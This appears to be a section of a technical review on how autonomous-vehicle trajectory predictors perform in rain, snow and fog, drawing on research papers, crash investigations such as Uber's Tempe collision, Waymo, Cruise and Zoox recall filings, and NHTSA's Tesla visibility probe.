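A label such as "rain" leaves out much of what affects driving. In Hjelkrem's data, about 84 per cent of the vehicles on a wet road passed when there was no precipitation. A label based on falling rain would have marked these as clear weather, although the road was still slippery. The large difference between Indiana and Washington State also suggests that what a predictor learns about rain in one place may not apply in another.

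A measure of friction might work better. Luo, Geng and Zhang (2026), in *A hybrid car-following behavior prediction framework for snowy weather*, used one to predict how drivers accelerate behind another vehicle. Part of their method is a standard equation for following traffic, in which the maximum acceleration now depends on the friction coefficient $\mu$:

$$a(\mu)=a_0\left[1-e^{-\lambda(\mu-\mu_{\min})}\right].$$

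Here $a_0$ is the dry-road limit of 3.5 metres per second squared, $\lambda$ is 6.5 and $\mu_{\min}$ is 0.1. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the limit falls to about 1.7. A second equation predicts the speed of the vehicle in front, a neural network makes a separate estimate, and another learned model combines all three. In snow, the combined model's acceleration error was 28 per cent lower than the friction equation's alone and 9 per cent lower than the neural network's.

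The smaller gain is more informative because it measures how much the equations added to a learned model. But the method predicts only how a vehicle accelerates behind another, not its path through traffic. The source of its training data is also unclear. Luo and colleagues name the 311,908 Norwegian passages as the training data, but a detector at one fixed point cannot supply the three seconds of speed history that the method needs. That history would have to come from their other source, five months of road records from Narvik, Norway.

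*Trajectory Prediction for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Han, Lü and colleagues, 2026) combines path prediction with a separate step that recognises turns. This is a reasonable aim on slippery roads, where early braking makes it harder to tell whether a driver is turning or just being cautious. Luo and colleagues cite the work but give no error figures for it.

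### Adapting a predictor trained elsewhere

If there are too few recordings of snow to train a predictor from scratch, developers could start with one trained on dry roads and adjust it. The closest evidence involves a change of country rather than weather. In *COTTA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) took a version of QCNet trained on Argoverse 2 and tested it on vehicles in two South Korean cities, using two seconds of history to predict the next four seconds. The table gives the errors in metres.

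| Training | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 only | 0.767 | 1.460 |
| Korean data only | 0.540 | 2.720 |
| Argoverse 2, then the whole network on Korean data | 0.205 | 0.721 |
| Argoverse 2, then only the decoder on Korean data | 0.182 | 0.444 |

Adjusting only the decoder worked best and cut the original predictor's minFDE by 70 per cent. Park and colleagues emphasise the larger improvement, 84 per cent, over the version trained only on Korean data. That version's result is strange because its final error is five times its average error. Even if the error grew with the square of time, the final error would be only about three times the average. The comparison with the original predictor is therefore more reliable.

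The same approach could suit snow if the main difference is how people drive. If the tracks are also noisier, adjusting the whole network might work better, because an unchanged encoder would still rely on clean input. Park and colleagues had about 494,000 Korean training tracks, more than most developers are likely to have from heavy snow. They did not test whether the adjusted predictor had become less accurate on Argoverse 2, which would matter for a vehicle that drives in both dry weather and snow.

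## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

A self-driving vehicle on a public road faces real weather, real drivers and errors in its own tracks at the same time, and none of the experiments so far has reproduced that combination. Public evidence of how such vehicles cope comes mostly from crash investigations and recall filings, which explain individual failures well but give little indication of how common they are.

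### Crashes in which the forecast was wrong

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's predictions. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

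| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the neighbouring lane and still in turn |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
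| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

Uber's software predicted each object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually got the goal of continuing along it. An unknown object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. The software was also designed to discard an object's past positions whenever its class changed, even though they were good observations. It therefore tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without ever predicting that she would walk across the road.

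The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually. Within those limits, a stop from the car's speed of about 45 miles per hour (72 kilometres per hour) takes roughly 42 metres. The car was still about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact, so a correct forecast at that moment would have left just enough room to stop. When the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, only about 22 metres remained.

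The car's planning made matters worse. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second, and not to brake fully after that if it could no longer avoid the collision. The NTSB nevertheless named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down at her phone, and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The agency also blamed Uber's weak safety culture.

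Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. But Uber had also changed how the system combined sensor data, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the past positions helped.

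On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car had detected both halves of the bus until the rear half blocked its view of the front. The car braked too late because its software relied on a prediction that the hidden front half would keep moving forward and pull the rear along, even though the visible rear half was slowing down. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days.

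On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup at low relative speed, and a second Waymo car hit it a few minutes later. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles and reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that its software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. The filing does not give a cause. A predictor whose forecasts roughly follow the direction a vehicle faces would make this mistake, much as the networks in the 2023 robustness benchmark followed a false heading. The second collision suggests that the error was systematic.

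In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, a car edged out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi run by Zoox, an Amazon company, and then stopped. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the robotaxi may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" in such cases that the other car will keep going. It then plans for a movement that never happens, and above 40 miles per hour it may not have time to correct the plan. Best-of-six scoring misses this kind of error because it counts only the closest of six predictions, regardless of how much confidence the model assigned to the others.

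Bad weather caused none of these crashes. It was dry in Tempe, and Cruise, Waymo and Zoox attributed the others to how particular vehicles moved, without mentioning weather. Weather could plausibly cause similar faults, since fog may make a detector switch between classes and spray can hide half of a lorry. These cases are evidence that such faults can lead to a collision, but they don't show how often rain or fog causes them.

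### The investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

The most important official case about visibility concerns a driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise, rather than a driverless taxi. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) after four reported crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) estimates that the evaluation covers about 2.4 million vehicles. FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

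On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation (2026) lists glare and airborne obscurants, such as fog or dust, among the conditions of concern. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact.

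Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These failures occurred before the prediction step, so displacement error would not measure them.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that it has not seen every relevant crash, because gaps in Tesla's data and labels prevented a uniform search.

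The investigation does not cover ordinary rain. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and noted that wipers may clear general rain. It asked Tesla how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed in each. Those figures would help show how much worse a predictor's input becomes in fog. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, to alert the driver and then to disengage.

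The engineering analysis was still open in August 2026. Tesla had until 12 August to answer the questions about range and speed. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight others, including the one about the details of each crash.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

One recall from these two years is clearly about weather. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The fault lay in the decision to continue, since detection had worked at least well enough for the car to slow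 down and no other road user's path was involved.

The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 concerned closed motorway lanes and manual traffic control (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Judging by these subjects, neither recall concerned weather or the prediction of other road users' paths. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles and that some cars had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight entries into closed motorway lanes between 1 October and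 6 November, and three more after a software update meant to reduce them. California had barred Waymo's cars from its motorways days before the recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

Other filings show how hard it can be to assign a failure to one stage. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars drove at speed into motorway construction zones: they failed to recognise the zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes Zoox's recall of software that could lose track of a person lying next to a stopped car. In an earlier recall, which NHTSA quotes in a separate investigation, Zoox wrote that its cars "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard.

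| Recall | Problem | Likely stage | Weather involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, March 2025 | Braking hard for a collision that was not coming | Prediction or planning | Not mentioned |
| Zoox, early May 2025 | Too much confidence that a car would pull out | Prediction | Not mentioned |
| Zoox, late May 2025 | Losing track of a person beside the car | Tracking | Not mentioned |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Driving on into floodwater | Planning | Yes |
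| Waymo, July 2026 | Driving at speed into construction zones | Detection or planning | Not mentioned |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Entering closed motorway lanes | Detection or planning | Not mentioned |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Detection or planning | Not mentioned |

The stages in the table are inferences from short descriptions. The lack of a recall for wrong trajectory forecasts in rain is only weak evidence that such forecasts are rare, because a recall usually follows a failure that somebody noticed and could trace to specific software. A predictor that is 20 per cent less accurate in every shower might never lead to a recall.

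### How operators limit exposure to bad weather

A company's main protection is the operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather in which it allows its system to drive. Uber allowed tests on wet roads but ruled out heavy rain, falling snow and accumulated snow. The NTSB found that the software would not start away from a mapped route, but Uber relied on the human operator to observe the weather limits. A driverless taxi has no human operator on board, so either the car or a control centre must decide when the weather has become too bad.

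That decision needs current and local information. Heavy rain can flood one underpass while the next street stays passable, and a regional forecast is too coarse to show the difference. Waymo wrote in 2022 that its cars in San Francisco used their own sensors to measure fog and rain. If one car encounters dense fog, the operator can reroute the others. The method works only where cars are already driving, and the first car to arrive gets no warning.

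Slowing down also helps. Under the assumptions of the earlier stopping calculation, a car that can see only 50 metres ahead on a wet road must drive no faster than about 59 kilometres per hour to stop for a stationary obstacle. But a lower speed does not help when the car should stop, as the flooded road in San Antonio shows.

The strongest measure is to suspend service, everywhere or on selected roads. After the Las Vegas collision, Zoox paused all its driverless cars for two days, then resumed only on routes with speed limits below 40 miles per hour until it had updated the software. Waymo similarly restricted service based on weather after the San Antonio incident. Such restrictions can start within hours, whereas retraining and checking a predictor takes longer, but they also reduce the bad-weather driving a company could learn from.

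Operators have published more about where they drive in winter than about how well their predictors work there. Waymo, for example, has described winter test trips to Buffalo, New York, and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Such trips collect the snowy recordings that public datasets lack. But an outsider would need prediction errors from snowy and dry days, not just descriptions of the trips, to judge what the predictor had learned.

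### Crash rates by weather

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) is the best-known comparison of automated and human driving in different conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding took records of 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matched crashes that had happened in similar circumstances, and estimated which conditions were more typical of the automated vehicles' crashes.

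Automated driving systems had lower odds of a crash than human drivers in most of the comparable situations, but their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning. Neither exception concerns rain or snow, and the dawn and dusk result may depend on a small number of crashes.

The study is less informative about weather than it may seem, because crash records do not show how many kilometres each kind of vehicle drove in the rain. In a hypothetical example of why this matters, human drivers have 10 crashes per million kilometres in dry weather and 20 in rain, while a robotaxi fleet has 2 and 12. Humans do 10% of their driving in rain, but the robotaxis do only 2% of theirs, because their operator keeps them off the road in most storms.

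| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million km, dry | 10 | 2 |
| Crashes per million km, rain | 20 | 12 |
| Share of driving in rain | 10% | 2% |
| Crashes per million km, all weather | 11 | 2.2 |
| Share of crashes that happen in rain | 18% | 11% |

Rain multiplies the robotaxis' crash rate by six and the human rate by two. But the robotaxis do less of their driving in rain, so a smaller share of their crashes happen in rain, and a comparison based on crashes alone would suggest that they handle it better than humans do. Matching the crashes by place or time of day would not fully solve this, because an operator can withdraw its cars from a street when a storm arrives, leaving mostly human drivers there in the rain.

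### Why fleet averages cannot settle the question

In the same example, the robotaxis have 80 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers overall but only 40 per cent fewer in rain. The overall figure is the right one for judging the service as the company runs it, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the company expanded to a rainier city or stopped withdrawing its cars in storms. Even the figure for rain would cover only the rain in which the company chose to drive.

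Serious crashes in bad weather are also rare, which makes their rate hard to estimate. Suppose serious crashes happen once per 10 million kilometres in all weather. A fleet that drives 100 million kilometres, 2 per cent of them in rain, would expect ten serious crashes, 0.2 of them in rain. If it had none in rain, its true crash rate there could still be many times higher than in dry weather. Snow is rarer than rain in most of the places where robotaxis operate, so the crash rate in snow is even more uncertain.

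Better exposure data would help, but companies and regulators do not always collect it in a useful form. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for total mileage by month, driving mode and vehicle model. Those totals would be enough to calculate crashes per mile with FSD switched on, but not crashes per mile in fog.

Even exact crash rates for each kind of weather would not measure prediction accuracy, because a cautious planner or an alert driver nearby can prevent a collision after a wrong prediction. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox acknowledged wrong predictions in the filings, but did not give the errors in metres or report how often the same mistake had occurred without a collision.

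Companies could measure forecast accuracy without waiting for crashes. A vehicle can automatically score many of its own forecasts by comparing them with where it measures the same road users to be a few seconds later. An operator could publish the errors by horizon and measured rainfall, and the share of road users that the vehicle detected too late to forecast. In heavy rain, these measurements would come from the same impaired sensors used for forecasting, so the scores would need some independent checks.
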